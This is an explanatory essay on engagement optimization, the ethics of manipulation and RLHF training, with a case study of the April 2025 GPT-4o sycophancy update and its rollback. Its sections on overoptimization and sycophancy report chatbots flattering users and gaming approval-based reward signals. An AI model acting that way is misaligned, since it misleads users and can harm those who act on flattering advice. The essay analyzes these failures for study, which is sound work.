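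All three papers use simulated users who change according to rules the researchers wrote. The simulations show that an algorithm can find and exploit such a weakness where one exists, but not how malleable real people are. In the example above, ten posts transformed the user's tastes, whereas seven weeks of X's ranked feed moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. It would be hard for software to connect an effect that weak and slow with the posts that caused it, although a platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect very small effects.

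There is little field evidence either way. Google has used reinforcement learning to recommend videos on YouTube, but *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), which describes the system, reports viewing time, not whether viewers' tastes changed. The X experiment comes closest, because it found that a ranked feed changed which accounts people followed. But it did not test whether those people became more predictable, or whether X's software promoted activists because following them made users more profitable later. A direct test would give one group a recommender trained to maximize engagement over many months and another group a recommender trained to get the next click. Researchers would then show both groups the same random selection of posts to see whether their tastes had diverged.

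### Why short trials and long-term correlations can both mislead

Most of these trials lasted one to twelve weeks and changed the experience of individuals scattered across a platform. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among people who use it, reads newspapers written with it in mind, and votes for parties that have adapted to it. Allcott and colleagues caution that the effects could be quite different if many people left at once.

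The turnout experiments show how much such a trial can miss. About 98% of users in 2010 saw the notice, including most friends of those who did not, so the direct comparison did not capture influence between friends. Bond and colleagues could estimate that influence only by examining friendships separately, and their estimate was more than four times the direct effect.

Philine Widmer, one of the researchers in the X experiment, told PsyPost that its effects on opinion were small by conventional standards but emerged in just seven weeks, whereas people have used ranked feeds for years. The lasting changes in whom people followed give some reason to think the effects could accumulate.

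These weekly effects cannot keep adding up, however. If every week of extra hostile posts lowered warmth toward the other party by another 2.48 degrees, a year of them would lower it by 129 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effects must eventually level off or fade, but no trial has run long enough to show when. Short trials may also overestimate effects. Participants know they are in an experiment, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the deactivation study completed it. People who agree to give up Facebook for $150 may be those who get the least from it or most want to be rid of it.

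Observational studies can follow people for years, but they have trouble separating the effects of social media from the reasons people use it. For example, people may scroll more because they are already unhappy. Friends may also resemble each other because they influence each other, because similar people become friends, or because the same events affect them all. Jones and colleagues note that these three causes produce much the same patterns in the data. Prior unhappiness, existing similarities between friends, and shared events can each make influence look stronger than it is.

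The bias is not always in that direction. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* mentions a survey that followed American adults during the 2016 election and found no clear link between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data on mood, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions. A reader therefore can't correct a correlation by assuming that the true effect is some fraction of it.

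## When does using an average tendency count as manipulation?

Experiments can measure how much a feed or a headline changes people, but not whether the change was manipulation. A swindler who tricks a passer-by out of five dollars manipulates him, though a good teacher may change a student's life far more without manipulating her. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The everyday examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) include guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration. In each, one person wants something from another and influences that person to get it. But software may pick the winning message in an A/B test without wanting anything or knowing who is reading.

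### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Suppose a man loves martinis but has decided to drink less. If his friends openly wave martinis at him, they are tempting him, and he can take that into account. They are manipulating him if they secretly fill his feed with articles about the calories in alcohol, even though this helps him keep his resolution.

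On this account, manipulation doesn't have to target a specific person. Knowing someone's particular weaknesses makes it more effective, but many weaknesses are common enough to exploit without that knowledge. Manipulation does require someone who intends to keep the influence hidden. Researchers still define manipulation by AI in similar terms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see.

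Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as a way of leading someone astray. It describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological "levers", each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves a lever away from what the manipulator considers ideal, as when an advertiser leads a man to think a car will bring him youth and sex appeal. Passing on an honest mistake is therefore not manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle has since widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgment. This version could cover a feed that tempts people to keep scrolling after they have decided to stop.

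Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. One of his examples is a marketing expert who sees more and more ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to wonder whether she should have children. Klenk also objects that requiring manipulation to be hidden makes it depend on the victim. On that view, a car dealer who appeals to a customer's pride has not manipulated him if the customer sees through it, even though the dealer behaved as he would have with a more gullible customer.

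Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively when two conditions hold:

- They use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something.
- They do not care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A plain A/B test on clicks very nearly meets both conditions. The publisher wants clicks, and a click counts the same whether the headline gave the reader a good reason to open the story or tricked her into it. Any care about that difference has to come from outside the test, such as from an editor who rejects misleading headlines before it begins.

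### Incentive without intention

Computer scientists have tried to break the concept into parts that they could measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four dimensions:

- Incentive: changing people's behavior, beliefs or feelings would raise the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.
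- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on one proposal, the influence leaves people worse off overall than they would have been without it.

An incentive is a property of the training setup, so a system can have one without having thoughts or wishes. To find an incentive, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to whatever they affect, and from there to the reward. If a path from action to reward passes through someone's beliefs or mood, the system has an incentive to influence them. For a chatbot trained on ratings, the path runs from the answer, through what the rater believes about it, to the score, so both correct answers and answers that merely sound correct can earn high scores.

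Testing can favor misleading headlines even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose an editor writes ten headlines in good faith and one happens to be misleading. If it draws the most clicks, a bandit algorithm will give it most of the traffic, because the algorithm stores only views and clicks and can't distinguish a misleading headline from an honest one. If misleading headlines tend to draw more clicks, they will be overrepresented among the winners over thousands of stories.

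An incentive to manipulate doesn't guarantee manipulation, because a system may have too little data or ability to act on it. Carroll and colleagues use intent to separate systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that influence people by accident. They say that attributing intent to a system implies nothing about its moral status, and that its designers remain responsible. But the tests for intent give conflicting results. The first is whether the system would adapt to keep its influence if people began to respond differently. A simple bandit passes this test, since it moves traffic away from a headline when readers stop clicking. The second is whether the system foresees the result of its action. The bandit fails this test if the result is a false belief, because it has no model of what readers believe.

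The other two dimensions, covertness and harm, are no easier to measure. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Measuring a feed's harm requires a baseline, and it is unclear whether that should be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

Philosophers have several ways of dealing with an algorithm that tries out variations and keeps whatever raises engagement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four:

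- Manipulation needs no intention, so the algorithm can manipulate.
- Manipulation needs intention, so the algorithm cannot.
- The algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or its influence is merely "manipulation-like".
- The influence is manipulative if the algorithm, or the people who designed it, took too little care over how it works.

Ordinary cases support the last answer. Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, a person need only aim to get them to do something and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives her neglectful relatives extravagant gifts that make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. If recklessness is enough, it also matters what a company knew. Facebook's engineers may not have foreseen that giving comments more weight would reward hostile posts, but keeping the weights was harder to excuse after the company's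 own data scientists had reported the problem.

### A headline, a feed and a chatbot

Leaving intention aside, the three accounts can be applied to three kinds of system.

| Case | Hidden influence | Leading people astray | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headline withholds a key fact | Usually no, since readers can see that something is missing | Only if the story doesn't deserve the curiosity | Yes, if clicks alone decided |
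| A feed favors provocation | Yes, for users who don't know how it ranks posts | Yes, if the anger is out of proportion | Yes, if engagement alone set the weights |
| A chatbot flatters | Yes, if the user takes the praise as an honest assessment | Yes, if the praise is undeserved | Yes, if approval alone shaped the answer |

The accounts differ most on the headline. "She Didn't Believe It When She Saw It" openly withholds what "it" is, so a reader who clicks knows roughly what is happening. If she then loves the article, only Klenk's account implies that the publisher acted manipulatively, which seems harsh. By contrast, a headline might read "Actor Rushed to Hospital" when the story is about the birth of his daughter. Readers cannot see that anything is missing, and many will form a false belief, so the headline would be manipulative under all three accounts if the editor chose it to get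 clicks.

Whether the feed manipulates users depends largely on what they know. Klenk imagines a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favors emotionally charged posts, and knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful. If manipulation must be hidden, nobody has manipulated her, but the same posts may have manipulated a neighbor who knows less. Noggle's account raises a different difficulty, because anger is sometimes the right response to the news. An average anger score can't distinguish outrage at a real scandal from outrage at a distorted quotation, so someone would have to judge the individual posts.

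The clearest case is a chatbot that tells a user her weak business plan is brilliant because raters tended to prefer praise. The praise can mislead her only if she takes it as a judgment of the plan, and nothing in the conversation shows her that training rewarded it. Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not grasp what a reason is. Chatbots can now explain their answers at length, which weakens that argument, but they may also give fluent explanations because raters liked them.

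None of these cases requires an identifiable victim. If a headline wins an A/B test by tricking readers, no one can tell which of the people who clicked would otherwise have skipped it.

### Does the word cover too much?

A free choice can still be the result of manipulation, so users may be manipulated even though they choose to click. A fraud victim, for example, may sign the check himself. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation generally leaves people to make their own decisions, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. On Massimo Renzo's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator exploits people's ability to act on reasons for his own ends.

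People also make choices they don't endorse. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit did not want the political posts that the algorithm favored, and participants in *Digital Addiction* chose to limit their own app use. These results show that what people engage with can differ from what they would choose on reflection. That difference alone doesn't establish manipulation, because people can regret a choice, such as ordering dessert, that nobody manipulated them into making.

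Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. Their answers would be better evidence than clicks but would still miss some cases, since people whose tastes have shifted may approve of the shift because of their new tastes.

Another objection is that all communication unavoidably influences people. A surgeon has to describe an operation in terms of survival or death, and patients are more likely to accept it if told that it has a 90% survival rate than if told that it has a 10% death rate. Every feed likewise has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door on the way to the interview. Engagement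 optimization differs from this example because the company may not know how it is influencing users, though it has chosen a rule that keeps whatever influence increases engagement.

The objection that the word "manipulation" becomes empty is stronger, especially against Klenk. He accepts that a great many sales would count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation is not always wrong. His reply is consistent, but it means calling a feed manipulative is no longer a criticism. Carroll and colleagues have a similar worry about proposals to treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that orders math exercises to help students learn would count as manipulative, even though its purpose is to influence students and they may have asked for it.

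Using an average tendency counts as population-level manipulation only if it works through a shared weakness and fails to serve people's considered judgment. A headline chosen through A/B testing doesn't qualify if it leads people to a story they are glad to have read. But a feed that gets people to reply to posts they would rather not see may well be manipulative, even if no one at the company intended it to be.

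### Did anyone agree to be tested?

Consent became a public issue in 2014, when Kramer and colleagues published Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion. Facebook had not asked users whether they wanted to take part, but the researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they opened an account. In an expression of concern, the journal acknowledged that US rules on human research did not bind Facebook as a private company, but said Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

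A/B tests are ordinary practice. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users in A/B tests on social media do not consent and rarely know about the experiment. It describes the risk as usually minimal, but suggests seeking consent or explaining the test afterwards when the subject is sensitive or the method might be deceptive.

Some of the discomfort may be about experiments themselves. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that he printed the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he put up posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a 1-to-5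 scale of appropriateness, badges scored 3.9, posters 4.4, and the experiment 2.7. Across the four experiments whose comments the researchers classified, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people involved. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy imposed on everyone made this complaint, although the policy involved no more consent.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, dispute this interpretation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that assigns one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. When they reanalyzed seven of the nine scenarios to account for people objecting to different policies, the tests scored 3.48 on average, close to the 3.44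 for people's less-preferred policy. They argue that Facebook's experiment angered people because it included a treatment they found objectionable in itself.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) had 1,955 people rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants rated the test lower on average than their own less-preferred policy. Twenty-four percent objected to the test but to neither policy, so some aversion to experiments is real. But it is far from universal, since 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

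Aversion to experiments can be a poor guide to ethics. *Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom experiments, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is also experimenting, but without a comparison group. But Meyer and colleagues chose pairs of policies that people already accepted, and the tests were meant to find which better served a purpose such as patient safety. An engagement test may include a version that users would reject, and may select it because it serves the company. Asking permission for the test would not remove that problem. Even if Upworthy had told every visitor about its experiments, a misleading headline that won would still have misled later readers.

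## What do these precedents predict for AI trained on pooled approval?

A misleading headline can win an A/B test even if nobody meant to mislead, because the test counts only clicks. Chatbot developers also select for what people respond to. They train on pooled approval, which combines many people's ratings, comparisons or reactions into one signal. An essay on jasmi.news, written after users caught ChatGPT flattering them in April 2025, attributes both practices to the same business habit of shipping whatever raises the metrics. It quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, who once called algorithmic feeds "the first at-scale misaligned AIs". The comparison is good up to a point, and the details of chatbot training show its limits.

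### How ratings become behavior

A language model first learns to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers usually begin this further training with examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to shape tone, format and other qualities that people can recognize more easily than they can specify.

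In RLHF, the model first samples two or more responses to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. The developers then fit a preference model to these choices. The preference model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, the score r, for any response.

The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a strength p, and response 1 beats response 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each p as eʳ gives the formula Meta used to score advertisements for AdLlama, in which only the difference between the scores matters. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for each comparison is

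loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Once training has minimized the total loss, the preference model can score responses that no person has rated.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm maximizes

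average score − λ × KL

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's responses have drifted from those of the starting model, and the penalty weight λ sets the price of drifting. Too much drift can leave a chatbot repeating itself or switching languages. For a single prompt, the best possible solution is

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/λ)

If one response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^(1/λ). That factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a small difference in score can become a large difference in behavior.

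### Pushing a score too far

Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot writes n responses, and the software delivers the one with the highest score. A/B testers pick the best arm in the same way, but they use the audience's reaction instead of a preference model's prediction. Best-of-n sampling has the same winner's curse, because the highest score reflects both the response's quality and the preference model's overestimate of it.

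For a headline editor, the winner's curse mostly meant disappointment. With a chatbot, stronger selection can make the results worse. This is overoptimization, in which a proxy metric keeps rising while the outcome it stood for stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one fixed "gold" preference model stand in for the public. They trained other preference models on its choices, optimized against those, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

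gold score = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of KL, a is the strength of the early gains, and b is how quickly the preference model's errors catch up with them. The drift penalty turned out to be less useful than one might hope. It raised the preference model's score at a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it worked more like a brake than like better steering.

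Some newer methods train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, with no separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same curve fits these methods. Smaller models, and models allowed to drift less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

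The symptoms in early chatbots were easy to recognize. Lambert lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!", repetition, hedging, excessive apologies and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. When they optimized a chatbot against the first model, its scores from the second stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples.

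More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting the chatbot drift further stops helping once KL passes roughly the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues ran that range of data sizes with a large gold model and much smaller preference models, and the best achievable gain grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

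In all these experiments, another model stands in for the public or the judge. The experiments measure how far a preference model departs from the approval it is supposed to predict, and more comparisons narrow that gap. But people may also approve of things that are bad for them, and collecting more of their approval doesn't correct that problem.

### When the votes are right and the answer is wrong

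Suppose a chatbot can answer a question either plainly or with flattery. Compared with the plain answer, flattery leaves 60% of people 1 unit better off each. It leaves the other 40% 5 units worse off each, perhaps because they are about to act on the advice. On average, flattery makes people worse off by 1.4 units, since 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

The comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not by how much. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, flattery wins 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry fit scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the plain answer. The table shows how training changes a model that initially flatters in half of its responses. Both averages count the plain answer as zero.

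| Penalty weight λ | Flattering responses | Average score | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.24 | −0.84 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.28 | −0.97 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.40 | −1.38 |

Best-of-n sampling produces flattery 98% of the time with only six samples, because all six will be plain just once in 64 times. This would be true even if flattery's lead were 0.01 instead of 0.41, since only the order of the scores matters.

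The preference model in this example predicts the raters' choices perfectly, so more comparisons would not change its scores. The example is also slightly optimistic about the raters, because it assumes that the 40% know the answer is bad for them. Raters who can't tell good advice from bad while rating it may well choose the flattering answer too.

In another respect, the example is too pessimistic, because it assumes that people notice a difference of 1 unit every time. Suppose instead that each person picks flattery with probability 1/(1 + e^(−su)), where u is its value to that person and s is how sensitive their choices are to that value. If s is 1, people who gain slightly from flattery choose it only 73% of the time, and people who lose badly almost never do. Flattery then loses with 44% of the votes, and it wins only when s is above about 1.6. Noisy choices give some information about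 how much people care, because people choose less consistently when the difference matters less to them, and this information is lost if raters are perfectly consistent.

### What voting theory adds

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for influences on people's choices that the training data leave out, such as who the rater was. When raters differ in this way, fitting one score for everybody amounts to combining their preferences by a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the voting rule is close to the Borda count. With enough data, a flexible enough preference model ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win against the other responses in the sample.

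What a chatbot learns can depend on which drafts it happens to produce for rating. Suppose it sometimes gives a third, vague answer. Everyone prefers the plain answer to the vague one. The 60% who prefer flattery to the plain answer also prefer it to the vague one, while the other 40% do not. If all three answers are equally common, flattery wins 60% of its contests with the others and the plain answer wins 70%, so the plain answer now gets the higher score even though nobody's preferences have changed. If the vague answer makes up less than a fifth of the sample and the other two remain equally common, flattery scores higher again. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar fault, in which adding near-copies of one response changes the scores of others.

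The missing information about intensity is harder to make up for. Even with only two responses and unlimited comparisons, win rates can't reliably show which response is better for people on average. An even split might mean that nobody cares, or that two opposing camps care a great deal.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how much welfare can be lost by pooling people's preferences. It describes the single preference model as a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everybody's choices. Distortion is the highest average welfare that any chatbot could have achieved, divided by what the trained chatbot achieves in the worst case. For large s, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about s/2. RLHF's distortion is at least about s, and it can grow exponentially with s when developers limit drift from the starting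 model, so this usual protection against overoptimization can make the losses from pooling worse. These results come from worst cases constructed to make the method perform badly, so they don't show how much welfare is lost with a typical chatbot.

### One rule that suits everybody

A model can please people who hold opposite views by endorsing what each user has just said. Pooling approval therefore doesn't cancel out raters' preference for agreement, as it might cancel out their opposing biases about politics, religion or the quality of a business plan. The model doesn't need a profile of the user, because the user states the opinion in the prompt.

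Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens the habit. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let q be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. With the ideal solution given earlier, training changes that share by

q(1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/λ) among agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average among all responses. If the model almost always corrects the mistake already, q(1 − q) is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Otherwise, the direction depends on which kind of response has more very high scores.

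Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing responses score lower on average than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is crude and loses 99% of the time. Agreeing responses then score slightly lower on average than corrections. But if half of all responses agree before training and λ is 0.1, training eliminates the crude ones and favors the tactful ones, so 98% of responses agree afterward.

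Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available preference models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. For each of many factual questions to which the user suggested a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common as n grew, and on the others it made sycophancy less common. So optimization amplifies whichever kind of response scores higher, which for most of these questions was the correction.

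### How close is the match with headlines and feeds?

The parts of the two processes correspond fairly well.

| Headline tests and feeds | Training on pooled approval |
|---|---|
| An arm, such as one headline | One response to a prompt |
| Clicks, replies, watch time | Comparisons, ratings, "thumbs up" reactions |
| The average response of an audience | The score from a preference model |
| Shipping the winner to everyone | A training update that makes high-scoring responses more likely |
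| Guardrail metrics and editors' vetoes | The drift penalty and the developers' own tests |

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) went further and used an engagement metric directly to train language models. They first trained a preference model on votes on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment would earn at least 40% of the score of the one it replied to. The preference model classified 71% of comments correctly, even without the names of authors and communities. They then used it to train six language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary chat prompts.

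All six models became slightly better at recognizing humor and did worse on a test of resisting popular misconceptions. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so the training had not simply damaged them. With prompts taken from Reddit, three models got worse on the misconceptions test and three improved. Scott and Roberts attribute the loss of accuracy to the votes themselves.

Sycophancy did not clearly increase. With ordinary prompts it fell in five of the six models, though the change was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that Reddit's voters are mostly onlookers, who gain nothing when a comment flatters somebody else. Shapira and colleagues similarly conjecture that paid raters who judge answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than those who judge answers to a stranger's. If so, it matters a good deal whether developers collect ratings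 from hired evaluators or from users during their own conversations.

Some other differences make chatbots more worrying than these precedents. A simple bandit algorithm starts from zero with each new story, but a preference model reads the text, so it can learn from questions about poetry that people prefer praise and apply this to questions about medicine. The chatbot also writes new responses, so training can search through far more of them and has more chances to find one that the preference model overrates.

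The chatbot also starts with a great deal of information about people from its training text, which includes sales advice, love letters and arguments, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error that people like compliments. The formula for the ideal solution multiplies a response's starting probability by a factor based on its score, so ratings need only make an existing habit more frequent. Upworthy's writers, by contrast, had to invent each curiosity gap before a test could select it.

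A chatbot can respond to doubts and adjust to what the user says over many turns, whereas a headline is a single attempt to attract a reader. Users can also benefit from this by asking for evidence or harsh criticism. But they often come for advice and may act on it, so they can lose much more than the few seconds wasted on a disappointing headline. For example, a user may lose their savings on a weak business plan that a chatbot called brilliant.

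Other differences are encouraging. A rater who compares two answers makes a judgment, which a click doesn't require, so ratings should be closer to what people would want on reflection. A "thumbs up" in the middle of a conversation probably falls between the two. RLHF is also now only part of a chatbot's training. Developers use automatic checks to reward correct solutions in mathematics and programming, and they use other AI models to grade responses against written principles. A user's approval can't make a wrong proof pass an automatic check. There is no comparable check for whether a poem is good or a plan is wise, so sycophancy should be worst on questions of taste, personal advice and self-assessment.

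### What should happen if the comparison holds

The history of headline tests and feeds suggests six predictions, each of which evidence about chatbots could contradict.

1. Influence will need no record of the person. Most of the gain from Yahoo's news recommendations needed none, so a stateless system, which keeps nothing about a user between sessions, should still flatter. If sycophancy vanished whenever a chatbot lacked a user profile, the comparison with A/B testing would be a poor one.

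2. Training will exploit surface features first. Raters can see length, confidence, neat formatting and warmth at a glance, while checking a fact takes work. These features should change early and strongly, including where they add nothing to the answer.

3. The metric will rise while unmeasured outcomes fall. Misleading thumbnails did this on YouTube, and a chatbot update should sometimes raise approval and lower accuracy, or the quality of users' decisions, and the developer's main charts will show only the improvement.

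4. Good averages will hide harm to a minority. The 60/40 example shows how. Such harm should appear when researchers examine particular groups, for instance people in a mental health crisis, and be hard to see in overall satisfaction.

5. Companies will let favorable aggregates override staff warnings. Facebook's reluctance to fix its 2018 feed ranking at the expense of engagement is the main precedent.

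6. Effects will be small per person and large in total, as with Facebook's voting notice. Suppose a flattering update led one user in 10,000 to abandon a medical treatment. A service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such cases. If 1% of users would have abandoned treatment anyway, a company would need about 16 million people in each arm of an A/B test to detect the increase reliably, even if it somehow recorded the outcome.

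The predictions about user records, unmeasured outcomes and hidden minorities are better supported than the one about staff warnings, because they follow almost directly from how averages and proxy metrics work. The prediction about staff warnings depends on how managers behave and rests mainly on documents from a single company. A developer with different priorities, or more fear of lawsuits, could respond to warnings differently.

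The feed experiments also support a rival prediction, that AI's influence on beliefs will stay weak. The trials mostly found small changes in political attitudes or none, although feeds reliably increased use of the product, which the companies had optimized for. Training on approval rewards agreeing with people, which is unlikely to change their minds, though it may make them surer of what they already think.

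## What happened when chatbots were tested on users at scale?

OpenAI and Meta have both let large numbers of users help decide which version of a chatbot to ship. OpenAI had to withdraw one of the versions it chose within days. Meta's program ran for over a year and mostly achieved its aim of increasing engagement.

### Companion apps came first

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, raised the issue of emotional dependence on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. One of them, Replika, ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that many Replika users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed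 the companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies.

OpenAI's staff argued over whether to keep supplying the app. Some thought it too risky, while others said adults should decide for themselves. OpenAI and the company behind the app eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

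Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Talkie have since attracted millions of users. Conversation is the whole service, so their makers have an obvious reason to train for engagement. But *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's AI characters, describes the development of such chatbots as largely opaque, and is itself by far the most detailed account of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

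By April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had updated its default model, GPT-4o, five times in just under a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored each response for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked it. The weights on those signals shaped how the model behaved.

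The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure at ChatGPT, whose head, Nick Turley, had come from consumer technology companies.

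HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had built one in 2022.

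OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh good test scores and happy users against the impressions of a few experienced colleagues. They launched HH, starting the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finishing it the next day.

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

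That previous version, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not roll back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, the test measured only whether users preferred HH to a chatbot that already flattered them.

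The episode fits two of the predictions drawn from headlines and feeds. The measured outcomes improved while an unmeasured one got worse, and the company trusted favorable averages over a warning from its own staff. But OpenAI reversed its decision within four days of starting the rollout, whereas Facebook took years to undo its 2018 ranking change. Users can show a chatbot's flattery in a screenshot, which probably made the problem much easier to notice than a shift in millions of separate feeds.

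### Was the thumbs-up to blame?

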